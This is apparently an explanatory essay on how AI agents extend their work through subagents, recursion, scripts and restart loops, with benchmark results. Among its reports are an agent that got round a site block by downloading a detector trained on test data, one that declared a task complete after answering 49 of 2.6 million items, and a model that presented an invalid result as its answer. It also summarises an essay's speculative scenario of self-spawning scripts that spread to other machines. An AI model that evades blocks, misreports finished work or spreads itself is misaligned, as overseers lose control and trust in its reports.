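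In 2022, a critic argued that the relay's failure was predictable from everyday experience in companies. People can divide some kinds of work well, as assembly lines show, but the safety proposal can succeed only if nearly every part of a hard problem divides well. A single part that doesn't can make the whole effort fail. A business owner who knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer who knows contract law will usually write a worse contract together than one person who knows both. Companies have a strong commercial incentive to solve this problem but still have no general solution.

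An engineer who agreed with the criticism argued that replacing a ten-person team designing a complex device with a hundred people, each with a tenth of the time, would ruin the project. Members of such a team have to keep explaining things to one another until their knowledge overlaps heavily, because the best fix for a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm, and someone who knows only about the laser will not think of it.

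Defenders replied that copies of one model, unlike employees, needn't compete for promotion or credit, and that economic theory traces many organizational inefficiencies to conflicting interests. The critic answered that small companies where people share a goal and play little politics still have serious coordination problems. Even people who trust one another may not know how much work a request will create for a colleague.

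The critic found another reply more persuasive. A human organization has to teach its procedures to every employee, but a developer who works out a good procedure for one model can reuse it in every copy. The developer could therefore put much more effort into the procedure. The critic thought that proposals relying on this advantage should make it central and test it with people first.

One defender also expected very large trees of agents to find new strategies. If every agent can ask two subquestions and the tree is 100 levels deep, the bottom level alone has 2^100 agents, far more than any human organization. The critic replied that organizations usually get worse as they grow. In a large tree, persuasive answers may also spread further than correct ones, even if every agent is honest, because agents at each level pass up the answers they find convincing. The critic was more optimistic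 about trees whose agents can run experiments, since a test can show that a convincing answer is wrong.

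## Experiments with agents that call subagents

An agent uses one step to start a subagent and gets back the result of an entire run. The subagent has a fresh context and its own step limit, can run in parallel with other subagents, and usually returns a short report. For example, a parent limited to 50 steps might ask a subagent why a test fails. If the subagent takes 45 steps to read 30 files and replies with one paragraph, the parent has used one step and its prompt has grown by one paragraph.

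The short prompt also saves tokens because the scaffold resends the whole conversation at every step. Thirty files of 2,000 tokens each would add 60,000 tokens to every later call. Over 20 more steps, that comes to 1.2 million tokens, compared with 10,000 for a 500-token report.

In experiments, subagents have let systems handle much longer inputs and finish sooner. But when a team of agents gets the same total budget as a single agent, the team seldom does better unless the task divides into independent parts.

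### What a short report leaves out

In the office's document job, a subagent might report that documents 41 to 80 contain no errors. The parent then can't notice that documents 52 and 312 give different prices for the same product, because neither price appeared in a report.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, state this loss formally. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in its context, and M the messages that a team derives from C. Then

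I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. An agent that has C could always write the same messages itself and then decide from those alone, so its lowest achievable error rate can't be higher than the team's.

The argument assumes that the agent uses its context perfectly, but real models overlook things in long prompts. It also assumes that the messages contain nothing from outside C, but subagents can read material that would never fit into the parent's context and report information the parent couldn't have learned alone.

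A scaffold can reduce the loss by keeping the full results. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that carries only a short summary of the run from one decision to the next. The workers' full outputs stay in a memory, where the controller can reread them or pass them to another worker. This helps only if the controller detects when it needs them.

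### A model that calls itself on pieces of its input

*Recursive Language Models*, by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, first appeared in December 2025. It describes a scaffold for inputs that are too long for the model's context window. The scaffold never puts the whole input into the prompt:

1. It stores the input as a variable in a Python programming session. It tells the main model, called the root, only how long the input is, how it begins and how to access it.
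2. The root writes code to inspect the input, for example by searching for a keyword or printing a few lines.
3. The scaffold runs the code and shows the root only the length and beginning of any printed output.
4. The root's code can cut the input into pieces, call a model on each piece inside a loop, and store the answers in other variables.
5. The cycle repeats until the root puts its answer into a variable called "Final", which the scaffold returns to the user.

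The answer is also stored in a variable, so it can be longer than the model could write in one call. In one run, the program combined the results of many calls into a list of 10,731 pairs.

The researchers tested the method with GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a context window of 272,000 tokens, as the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls on pieces of the input. The CodeQA benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions about large collections of code. Questions in BrowseComp-Plus require facts from several of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires the model to classify nearly every entry in a list and combine the results, and OOLONG-Pairs requires it to consider nearly every pair of entries. One baseline was a summary agent, which reads until its context is full, condenses what it has read, and continues.

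| Task and input length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Summary agent | Recursive, without calls on pieces | Recursive, with calls on pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA, 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($1.31) | 58.0 ($0.18) | 62.0 ($0.11) |
| BrowseComp-Plus, 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 70.5 ($0.57) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 91.3 ($0.99) |
| OOLONG, 131,000 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 56.5 ($0.43) |
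| OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 | 0.1 ($0.16) | 0.1 ($0.13) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

The scores are out of 100, with the average cost per question in brackets. According to the paper, the method can handle inputs up to about 100 times as long as the context window. In these tests, the longest inputs for GPT-5 were about 40 times its window.

The agent could handle longer inputs mostly because it stored them outside the prompt. On BrowseComp-Plus, the version that couldn't call a model on pieces of the input scored 88.0, only about three points below the full version. A different agent that could make such calls, but had the whole input in its prompt, scored zero. The calls mattered more on the two OOLONG tasks, where the model has to interpret every entry and a keyword search isn't enough. With Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, the version without these calls scored higher on CodeQA,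 66 to 56.

The median recursive run with GPT-5 cost less than the median run of GPT-5 alone, but a few recursive runs cost far more than any single call to the plain model. Costs varied partly because models differ in how readily they delegate. On OOLONG, GPT-5 made few calls, while Qwen3-Coder made a separate call for each line of an input with over 1,000 lines, even though a warning against making too many calls had been added to its prompt. On short inputs, the plain model did slightly better than the recursive version.

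The recursion depth in these tests was one, so the models that received pieces could not call further models. Stanford seminar slides, also titled *Recursive Language Models*, give a theoretical reason why one level can be too few. If every context holds S tokens, a root that writes out each call can make at most about S calls, and each call can run for at most about S steps. One level of recursion can therefore handle only problems that take up to about S² steps. The office has the same limit with one generation of subagents, because 40 agents can each check only 40 documents. According to the slides, deeper recursion can split any computable problem and exponentially reduce the context it needs.

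A root agent that writes programs is less restricted. If each pass adds a fixed amount of text to its context, the context window limits the number of passes, but a loop in the agent's code can start any number of subagent calls in one pass.

### Anthropic's research system

In June 2025, Anthropic described a product feature that answers research questions with a team of agents. A lead agent plans the search and saves the plan in case its context overflows. It then starts subagents that search in parallel, each with its own context, and decides from their reports whether to start more. A separate agent adds the citations at the end.

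A team of agents, with the larger Claude Opus 4 as lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, scored 90.2% higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal research tests. One task was to identify the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 stock index. The team found the answer by dividing the companies among its subagents, while the single agent ran its searches one after another and failed.

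The team also used many more tokens. Anthropic's single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its teams used about 15 times as many. If the same ratio held in the research tests, the team did nearly twice as well as the single agent while using nearly four times as many tokens. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the differences in performance on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The research tests therefore don't show how much of the team's gain came from dividing the work and how much came from doing more work.

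Early versions of Anthropic's system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question, or gave several subagents the same search. Anthropic added rules to the prompt, such as using one agent to find a simple fact and more than ten subagents only for complex research. It also warned that teams of agents are poorly suited to tasks with many dependencies, and that most programming tasks have fewer independent parts than research does.

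### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task set and design. In the first kind of team, the agents worked separately and a final call joined their answers. In the second, a lead agent directed the others and checked their work. In the third, the agents debated. The fourth had a lead agent but also let the other agents message each other directly. The single agent and the teams had the same tools and prompts, and each team shared roughly the same total allowance as the single agent.

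| Task set | Single agent's score | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score. Averaged over all the task sets and designs, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

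Subagents improved results on financial analysis because the parts of the task are separate. One agent can read news about regulation while another goes through company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. The lead agent then combines their findings. A single agent with the same allowance searched these sources in turn and covered each less thoroughly.

In the Minecraft tasks, every step depends on the one before. A single agent makes a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, putting six pieces of diorite on the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, a second to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting. The messages between them used up tokens that the agents needed for reasoning.

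Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. Their statistical model correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the combinations it had not seen, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in scores. The software and command-line tests used 20 tasks per combination, so the small changes there may be due to chance. The 45% figure may differ for newer models.

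The budgets may not have been exactly equal. The study reports a matched allowance averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but a single agent achieved about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as a team with a lead agent, even though their success rates were almost identical (46.6% and 46.3%). This suggests that messages between agents did not count towards the allowance, which would have favoured the teams.

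Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams of agents the same number of thinking tokens, from 100 to 10,000 per question. Each question required linking several facts, such as a person's birthplace and the river that runs through it. At 1,000 tokens, a single agent answered 41.8% correctly on average. A team that worked through the parts of a question in sequence answered 37.9% correctly, and one that worked on them in parallel answered 36.9%. At 10,000 tokens, a debating team came within a percentage point of the single agent. Teams did better at 100 tokens, but neither they nor the single agent could reason usefully with so few.

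The team's wrong answers often came from pursuing too many possibilities and losing track of the question. Sometimes an agent had found the right answer, but the final report left it out. The single agent still did better when the researchers replaced 30% of the words in the context with random ones, but the team did better when they replaced 70%. Breaking the work into steps can thus help when a model can't easily tell which parts of its context to trust.

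In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026), Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues tested six methods that design teams of agents automatically. The teams often cost around ten times as much as taking a majority vote of five answers from one model, and usually did no better. They were clearly better only on very hard mathematics questions, and only with the two strongest models. Many of the designs gave several agents overlapping roles, or amounted to asking the same question repeatedly.

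To check whether unsuitable tasks were to blame, Jwalapuram and colleagues built a task that divides cleanly into parts. Each problem embeds several investors' trades in a month of share prices, and the goal is to find who could first have reached a certain profit. The automatically designed teams still did worse than the vote. A team designed by experts did well with every model tested except GPT-4o, the oldest. People had chosen the parts in that design, as with the Towers of Hanoi. One agent identified the structure of the problem, and an ordinary program then assigned each investor to a separate chain of agents and compared the results.

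*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) added a planner and a critic to an agent with an already improved prompt. The average score rose by 0.015, which was not statistically significant, while the number of calls rose by 79%.

### Models trained to delegate

Most of these comparisons involved models that had not been trained to manage subagents. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K2.5 model to do so. *SwarmBench* (2026) calls the resulting system an agent swarm, in which a lead agent creates subagents during the run, chooses each one's role, tools and instructions, and combines their results.

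*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company's technical report, describes the training. The model learned by trial and error from a reward with three parts:

reward = λ₁ · (starting subagents) + λ₂ · (subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

Moonshot rewarded the lead agent for starting subagents because it otherwise tended to do everything itself. That reward alone would have encouraged it to start many pointless subagents, so Moonshot also rewarded finished subtasks. The weights on these two rewards, λ₁ and λ₂, fell to zero during training, which left only the reward for the quality of the result. Moonshot trained only the lead agent and used fixed copies of earlier versions of the model as subagents, because a good or bad final result doesn't show which subagent was responsible.

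Moonshot also changed how it counted steps. Training and testing limited "critical steps", which include only the slowest subagent in each group:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (lead agent's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

If the lead agent uses one step to start 40 subagents and each takes 50 steps, the stage counts as 51 critical steps, although the agents take 2,001 steps in all. Extra subagents don't count against a limit on critical steps, but they help the lead agent only if they shorten the slowest branch.

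Moonshot chose training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits on steps and tool calls, including searching many sources and reading very long documents. The prompts never told the model to work in parallel, but it learned to do so more and more. This is direct evidence that training under a limit on sequential steps can teach a model to delegate, though Moonshot wanted it to.

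The swarm raised the score on BrowseComp from 60.6% to 78.4%. A single agent that discarded its old context whenever it ran out of room reached 74.9%, so most of the gain was available without subagents. On WideSearch, which asks for long lists of facts, the swarm raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0%. To reach a given score there, it needed at most a third of the single agent's critical steps, and less than a quarter at the highest scores. Critical steps measure how long a user waits, so they don't show whether the swarm did less work in total.

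According to Kimi's announcement of the model, the lead agent could take at most 15 steps in the BrowseComp tests, and each subagent at most 100. The announcement also describes swarms of up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps. If a single run reached both figures, it took 100 times the lead agent's limit, with an average of about 15 steps per subagent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, cites company figures of up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for the next version, Kimi K2.6.

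Small models can also learn to delegate. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab trained Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples of a larger model working recursively. Its scores on their four main tasks rose by a median of about 28%, although the examples came from other tasks. The trained model also made fewer mistakes and cost less to run.

### How much extra work a step or token buys

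Delegation greatly extends what a parent can do within its own step cap, but it does much less to extend what the whole system can do within a total step budget. In the office's job, 250 subagents would use the same 12,500 steps as a chain of 250 episodes, plus 250 steps to start them, or about 1.3 steps per document. If each subagent checked only five documents but still needed ten steps for its instructions and report, the job would take 2,000 subagents and about 32,000 steps, or 3.2 per document. Smaller parts finish sooner, but a larger share of the steps goes to instructions and reports.

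These subagents never exchange messages with one another. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a single agent took an average of 7.2 turns per task, a team with a lead agent took 27.7, and a team whose members also exchanged messages took 44.3. A curve fitted to the averages predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, 22 times as many as for one. The curve is based on few points, but such growth would leave each agent very little of a fixed budget for its own work. Kim and colleagues put the practical limit at three or four agents.

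*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a higher number for building web applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but total token use kept rising as the team grew.

Whether several agents use a budget better than one also depends on how much a single agent improves with a larger budget. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models an agent's advantage over guessing as proportional to x^β, where x is its share of the budget. If n agents split the budget equally, each one's advantage shrinks by a factor of n^β. If their errors are independent and their advantages are small, having them vote strengthens the combined signal by a factor of √n. Splitting therefore helps only when β is below ½. With four agents, the combined signal is about 1.3 times as strong as that of a single agent with the whole budget when β =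 0.3, but only about three-quarters as strong when β = 0.7.

A single agent's gains usually level off as its budget grows, and extra coordination can then become worth the calls it uses. Dahal and colleagues counted every call by the controller and its workers against one budget. They compared their controller, which assesses progress and weighs several options before assigning work, with a simpler one that had access to the same workers but chose each action in a single call. With 1,200 calls on a test that requires rebuilding whole programs, the deliberating controller running on GPT-5.5 passed 71.5% of the checks, compared with 63.7% for the simpler one and 58.0% for OpenAI's Codex. The deliberating controller kept improving with larger budgets after the simpler one had levelled off, but with small budgets its overhead could make it perform worse. The budget limited calls rather than tokens,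 so part of the gain may have come from longer calls.

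## Experiments with agents that write programs to do the work

Subagents use tokens for as long as they work, so a budget that counts every model call eventually stops the whole team, while a program that calls no model can keep running after the budget is used up.

Models have written programs to solve puzzles that they couldn't solve by listing the moves. Agents have also used programs to process millions of items on token budgets that would have been enough for direct answers to less than 1% of them. But the programs often did the work much worse than the models would have done it directly.

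### A text model that answers with a script

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay from 2022, tells the story of a text model whose owner believes it is safe. The model has no memory between calls and no aims of its own, and it can't think coherently for longer than the equivalent of about ten seconds. The owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, it answers with a short shell script, which is a list of commands for a computer to run. The script works as follows:

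1. It asks the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips.
2. For each idea, it asks the model for code that carries the idea out.
3. It runs whatever code the model returns.

Each call to the model is as limited as before, but the script has a stated goal and a routine for pursuing it, so the essay counts it as a simple agent.

Everything up to this point requires only knowledge that language models can write simple programs and an estimate that trying many ideas this way would probably work. It doesn't require a hidden motive. The model has no information about how its owner runs it, so it makes up a plausible name for the command that calls it. The printed script also misspells a variable, so its request for code would leave out the idea.

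The owner reads the script and decides not to run it, because it might send thousands of emails or place a dozen orders. According to the essay, if the owner had run it, the script might have crashed or caused only those nuisances. In the worst case, one of the calls detects that the programs are badly coordinated and writes a new version of the script that passes information between them. Later calls improve on this, spread the programs to other machines, record their results in a database and shut down the less organized copies. All of this is speculative. The worst case requires many short calls to write reliable code for a situation that none of them has full information about, and as the essay notes, errors accumulate in code and can easily break it.

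The essay concludes that a model can be dangerous just because it is very good at finding answers, since starting an agent is often an effective answer. Forbidding the model to call itself wouldn't help much, because it could suggest calling a different model. Armstrong's satisficer also hands its job to something less limited, but to reach its own threshold, whereas the text model only proposes a script and has no stake in what happens next. The essay accepts that this makes it easier for the owner to say no, but nobody gets that choice when a scaffold runs the commands automatically.

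### A few lines of code for a million moves

The Towers of Hanoi provides the simplest demonstration of how much work a short program can do. MAKER, the system that asked a model for one move at a time, needed over three million calls to move twenty disks. This Python program prints a complete solution:

```
def move(n, source, target, spare):
    if n > 0:
        move(n - 1, source, spare, target)
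        print(source, "to", target)
        move(n - 1, spare, target, source)

move(20, "A", "C", "B")
```

To move a stack of n disks, the program moves all but the largest to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, and then moves the others on top of it. It moves each smaller stack by calling itself with one disk fewer, until there are none left to move.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimated that writing each move takes about ten tokens. Listing the 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks would therefore take more than ten million tokens, while the program takes fewer than 200. A model limited to 64,000 tokens of output can list the moves for 12 disks but not for 13. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves but changes only one number in the program.

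Models could write such programs years before they could run them as agents. *Programming Puzzles* (2021) reports that a small version of Codex (OpenAI's early code-writing model, not the later agent of the same name) solved the puzzle without being told its name. It seems to have recognized the puzzle from the word "disks" and adapted a published solution. When the researchers gave the variables less descriptive names, the model apparently could no longer solve it.

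### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The contrast between listing moves and writing a program became a matter of public argument in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, on four puzzles of adjustable size. The models had to list every move and could use up to 64,000 tokens. Their accuracy on the Towers of Hanoi collapsed at around eight disks or soon after, and including the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The models also began to reason less as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed. The researchers took these results as signs of a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning.

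Lawsen replied that the models had failed because the answers were so long that the models either ran out of room or stopped early to avoid writing too much. He asked four models for a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they answered in under 5,000 tokens with very high accuracy. This is weak evidence, because he ran too few trials for reliable statistics. Claude wrote most of the reply, and the technology news site The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had intended it as a joke and that it contained many mistakes. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, defended the Apple study partly on these grounds.

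Lawsen's own figures also show that the models failed well before they reached their token limits. A nine-disk solution takes 511 moves, or about 5,000 tokens. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for a complete solution, and none of their answers reached the limit.

Shorter answers didn't solve the problem either. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still had trouble at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks and often moved disks back and forth without making progress. MAKER got much further with short calls, but its builders put the strategy in every prompt and chose each move by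 a vote among several calls.

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, compared several methods directly. They gave four models five attempts each at every size, so the maximum score at each size was 20.

| What the model had to do | 3 disks | 5 disks | 7 disks | 9, 11 or 13 disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the moves in one answer | 20 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| List the moves over up to five calls, with notes | 20 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
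| Write a program and work through it in text | 20 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| Write a program for the computer to run | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The improvement came from having a computer run the code. Writing the method as code made little difference when the models had to work through it themselves. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes the same division of labour, in which the model proposes a procedure and the surrounding software executes it.

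If a model makes a mistake in writing a program, the program repeats it just as reliably. In another of the puzzles, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks, programs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all five attempts at every size from 3 to 13 blocks. Programs from DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length, succeeded in one of five attempts at each size. In a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers, none of the models' programs worked, even at the smallest size tested.

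Song and colleagues also report successes on a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river. These are hard to interpret because the researchers kept the boat sizes from the Apple study and, as Lawsen pointed out, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs when the boat holds three people.

In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) tested two models on a solvable version of the river-crossing puzzle, with 20 pairs and a boat for four. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a program that carried out a faulty plan, and presented the invalid result as its answer. The reasoning model o4-mini also began with a faulty plan, but it tested the plan in a simulation, found the error and switched to a method that worked. This was a case study, so it doesn't show how often either model would succeed.

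### Ten models and millions of items

Programs suit the Towers of Hanoi because an exact rule gives every move. Many repetitive jobs require judgement instead. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, tested whether agents can build a cheap substitute for their own judgement, which the researchers call "bottling". They used three workloads:

| Workload | Items | What the agent had to do for each item |
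|---|---|---|
| Product listings | 4.77 million | Copy out a given attribute, such as the material, or report that it is missing |
| Shopping searches | 2.62 million | Decide whether a product is an exact match, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant |
| Documents | 5.62 million | Estimate how likely it is that a language model wrote the text |

The researchers tested ten models released between February and September 2026, with two runs per model and task, for a total of 60 runs. Each run had a limit of ten hours and 5 million weighted tokens. Output tokens counted double, and input tokens that the provider had already processed and stored counted as a tenth. The agent had a graphics processor, internet access and the whole workload without the answers. It could call its own model but not the others, and those calls counted towards the token limit even when a program made them. It could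 check its time and token budgets at any time.

The prompt let the agents choose their own method, but the budget of five million tokens was too small to answer the items one by one. It allowed fewer than two tokens per shopping search and less than one per document. To show how far the budget would go, the researchers used all of it on direct answers from GLM 5.3 Flash, a cheap model from the Chinese company Z.ai. That was enough for 9,412 shopping searches, about 0.4% of the workload.

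Sonthalia and colleagues divide the token cost of a run into two parts:

C(X) = C_build(φ) + Σ c_exec(φ; xᵢ)

Here X is the workload and φ is whatever the agent builds, such as a set of rules, a small trained model, or a mixture that sends difficult items back to the original model. C_build is the total number of tokens the agent uses to explore the data, label examples, and train and test φ. For each item xᵢ, c_exec is the number of tokens φ uses in calls to the original model, and the sum runs over all the items. This sum was almost always zero, because the agents usually built a φ that didn't call the original model.

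The cost of answering items directly grows roughly in proportion to their number. Once an agent has built a self-contained program, more items need no more tokens. On the shopping searches, the runs with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cost an average of $26.28. Direct answers to the whole workload would have cost an estimated $17,273, or about two-thirds of a cent per search, so the cost of one run would have paid for direct answers to about 4,000 searches. At the same prices, a program for the office with 10,000 documents would cost about 40% as much as direct answers. The saving is far larger for millions of items.

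### Large savings and frequent failures

On the shopping searches, Opus 5's programs scored 0.499 on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights the four categories equally. Opus 5 scored 0.609 when it answered a sample of 1,000 searches directly, so the programs achieved about 82% of the direct score at roughly 1/657 of the cost. On the product listings, they achieved over 95% of the direct score at about 1/889 of the cost.

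The programs also performed fairly well compared with Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI designed for cheap, repetitive decisions. On the shopping searches, Opus 5's programs reached about 94% of Jev's score at a quarter of its projected cost.

Most runs did much worse. Only 6 of the 60 recovered at least 95% of the model's direct score. The results of 48 runs fell below the 95% confidence interval for the direct score, so sampling error in that score is unlikely to explain the gap.

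Many agents also did worse than a simple fixed procedure with the same token budget. In this procedure, known as distillation, the researchers trained two small language models on direct answers from GLM 5.3 Flash, using standard settings that they didn't adapt to the tasks. The better of the two models beat 31 of the 60 runs, and 21 runs did worse than both.

A model's score when answering directly poorly predicted how well its programs would score. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both scored about 0.44 when they answered questions about the product listings directly, but the programs they wrote averaged 0.405 for Terra and 0.154 for Sonnet 5. In both of its runs, Sonnet 5 applied a small ready-made model to the whole workload without training it for the task.

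More expensive runs did not reliably score higher either. To compare models across the tasks, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the score for uninformative answers and a perfect score each model closed. GLM 5.3 Flash closed 39% of the gap for less than a dollar per run. Opus 5 closed 42% for $29, and GPT 5.6 Sol closed only 6% for about $12.

Some agents never produced a usable program. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened the file of shopping searches with a tool that showed only the first 49 lines and warned that there were more. It answered those 49, left the other 2.6 million blank and declared the task complete with nearly all its tokens unused.

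One run produced a good result by breaking the rules. The researchers had blocked websites that offered the answers or models trained on them, and any attempt to open one returned an instruction not to get around the block. On the document task, when its usual source of models was blocked, GLM 5.3 Flash downloaded a detector from another site, despite having information that the detector's training data included part of the test collection. After an audit caught this, the researchers extended the list of blocked sites and replaced the run with a new one.

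### What the token cap and the time cap limited

The scaffold stopped 21 of the 60 runs for running out of tokens. Eight of these hadn't produced a complete set of answers. In one, GPT 5.6 Sol reasoned that it should monitor the budget, then started a script that called the model on thousands of examples one after another. The tokens ran out soon afterwards.

The researchers repeated all 21 runs with the same stated budgets but without stopping the agents when the tokens ran out. Some results improved greatly. Opus 5's average on the document task rose from 0.713 to 0.929 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), which was higher than its direct score. But with the new runs included, 47 of the 60 results were still below the confidence interval for the direct score, compared with 48 before. Running out of tokens was therefore not the main reason that most agents scored below the direct score.

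The token cap limited how many examples an agent could label and how much it could test, but it hardly affected the finished program's work on the millions of items. The cap could still stop a program that called the model, as it did with GPT 5.6 Sol's script. A similar cap would also stop the paperclip script, which calls a model for every idea, but would not affect the Towers of Hanoi program once it was running.

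The ten-hour time cap covered both building the program and doing the work. Even a program finished at once would have had to process about 156 documents per second to get through all 5.62 million in time. A program finished after nine hours would have needed to process about 1,560 per second. The cap therefore ruled out slow programs, however few tokens they used. No run reached the time cap, since the agents themselves ended the other 39 runs. The cap applied to the program only because it had to finish the work before the run ended. If someone kept the program and used it on next month's listings, neither cap would apply.

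## Who extends an agent's horizon: builders, operators or the agent

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers arranged for work to continue past the limit on one call or run. In everyday use, builders and operators make most of these arrangements. A person who writes a restart loop can extend an agent's work from a few hours to two weeks without changing the model. But newer products let the agent make some decisions that its operator used to make, such as when to start a subagent, when to wake up again and when to stop.

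### A compiler written in nearly 2,000 sessions

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch in two weeks. A C compiler translates programs written in C into instructions that a processor can run.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often solves part of a long problem and then stops to report or ask a question. Carlini kept it working with a few lines of shell script that run it in an endless loop. The script gives each session the same prompt from a file, saves the output to a log, and starts the next session as soon as one ends. Carlini also turned off Claude Code's permission requests and ran each agent in a container, which separates its commands from the rest of the machine.

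The prompt told Claude to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, choose what to do next and continue until the result was perfect. Carlini notes that Claude had no choice about continuing because the loop ran forever, though one agent once ended its loop by accidentally killing the program that ran it.

The project used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, and cost just under $20,000. Sessions averaged about a million input tokens, 70,000 output tokens and $10. If all 16 agents worked without a break, each went through about 125 sessions of 2.7 hours. A cap that halved every session's length would probably have changed little. The loop would have started about twice as many sessions, and the agents would have spent a larger share of their time working out the state of the project.

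The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines of code and can build a working version of Linux for three processor families. It passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

### How the work passed from one session to the next

Each session started in a new container, with no memory of earlier sessions. Carlini instructed the agents to keep detailed progress files and update them often. An agent stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches so that later sessions didn't have to repeat them.

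The code was in a shared repository managed by git, a version control system that records every change and helps combine changes from different people. Each agent worked on its own copy. To claim a task, it added a small text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git rejected the second claim and the second agent had to pick another task. After finishing, an agent merged the others' changes into its copy, sent the result to the shared repository and deleted its claim. The agents had no leader and no other way to communicate. Each one usually picked the "next most obvious" problem.

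The tests showed a new session which parts of the compiler still failed. They also replaced human review, since the loop never paused for a person to point out that the agents had misunderstood the task. Carlini wanted the tests to be nearly perfect because Claude would otherwise solve the wrong problem.

### What Carlini still had to do

Carlini put most of his effort into the agents' environment. He collected test suites, wrote scripts that built existing open-source programs, watched for the agents' mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Near the end of the project, the agents often broke old features when they added new ones, so he set up a system that tested every change and enforced the results more strictly.

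Carlini also adapted the tests to the model's weaknesses. Long output would have filled the agents' context, so the tests printed a few lines and saved the rest to a file. Claude can't track time and would run tests for hours, so he added a quick option that ran only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, which made it easy to notice when something had stopped working. The samples varied between agents so that the agents together still covered everything.

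Carlini contributed most to the division of labour when the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Until then they had worked on separate failing tests or separate programs. The kernel was one big task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler he could trust. Only the remaining files went through Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was in those files, and the agent could narrow it down by compiling more of them with GCC. This let each agent look for different bugs in different files. The agents had plenty of steps and money by then, but they still needed a person to find a way to split the task.

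The loop also couldn't make up for a weaker model. Carlini had tested earlier Claude 4 models on the same project. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Opus 4.6 also seemed near its limit by the end, because new features and repairs kept breaking what already worked. Carlini tried hard to fix several remaining faults and only partly succeeded.

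### What reviewers found wanting

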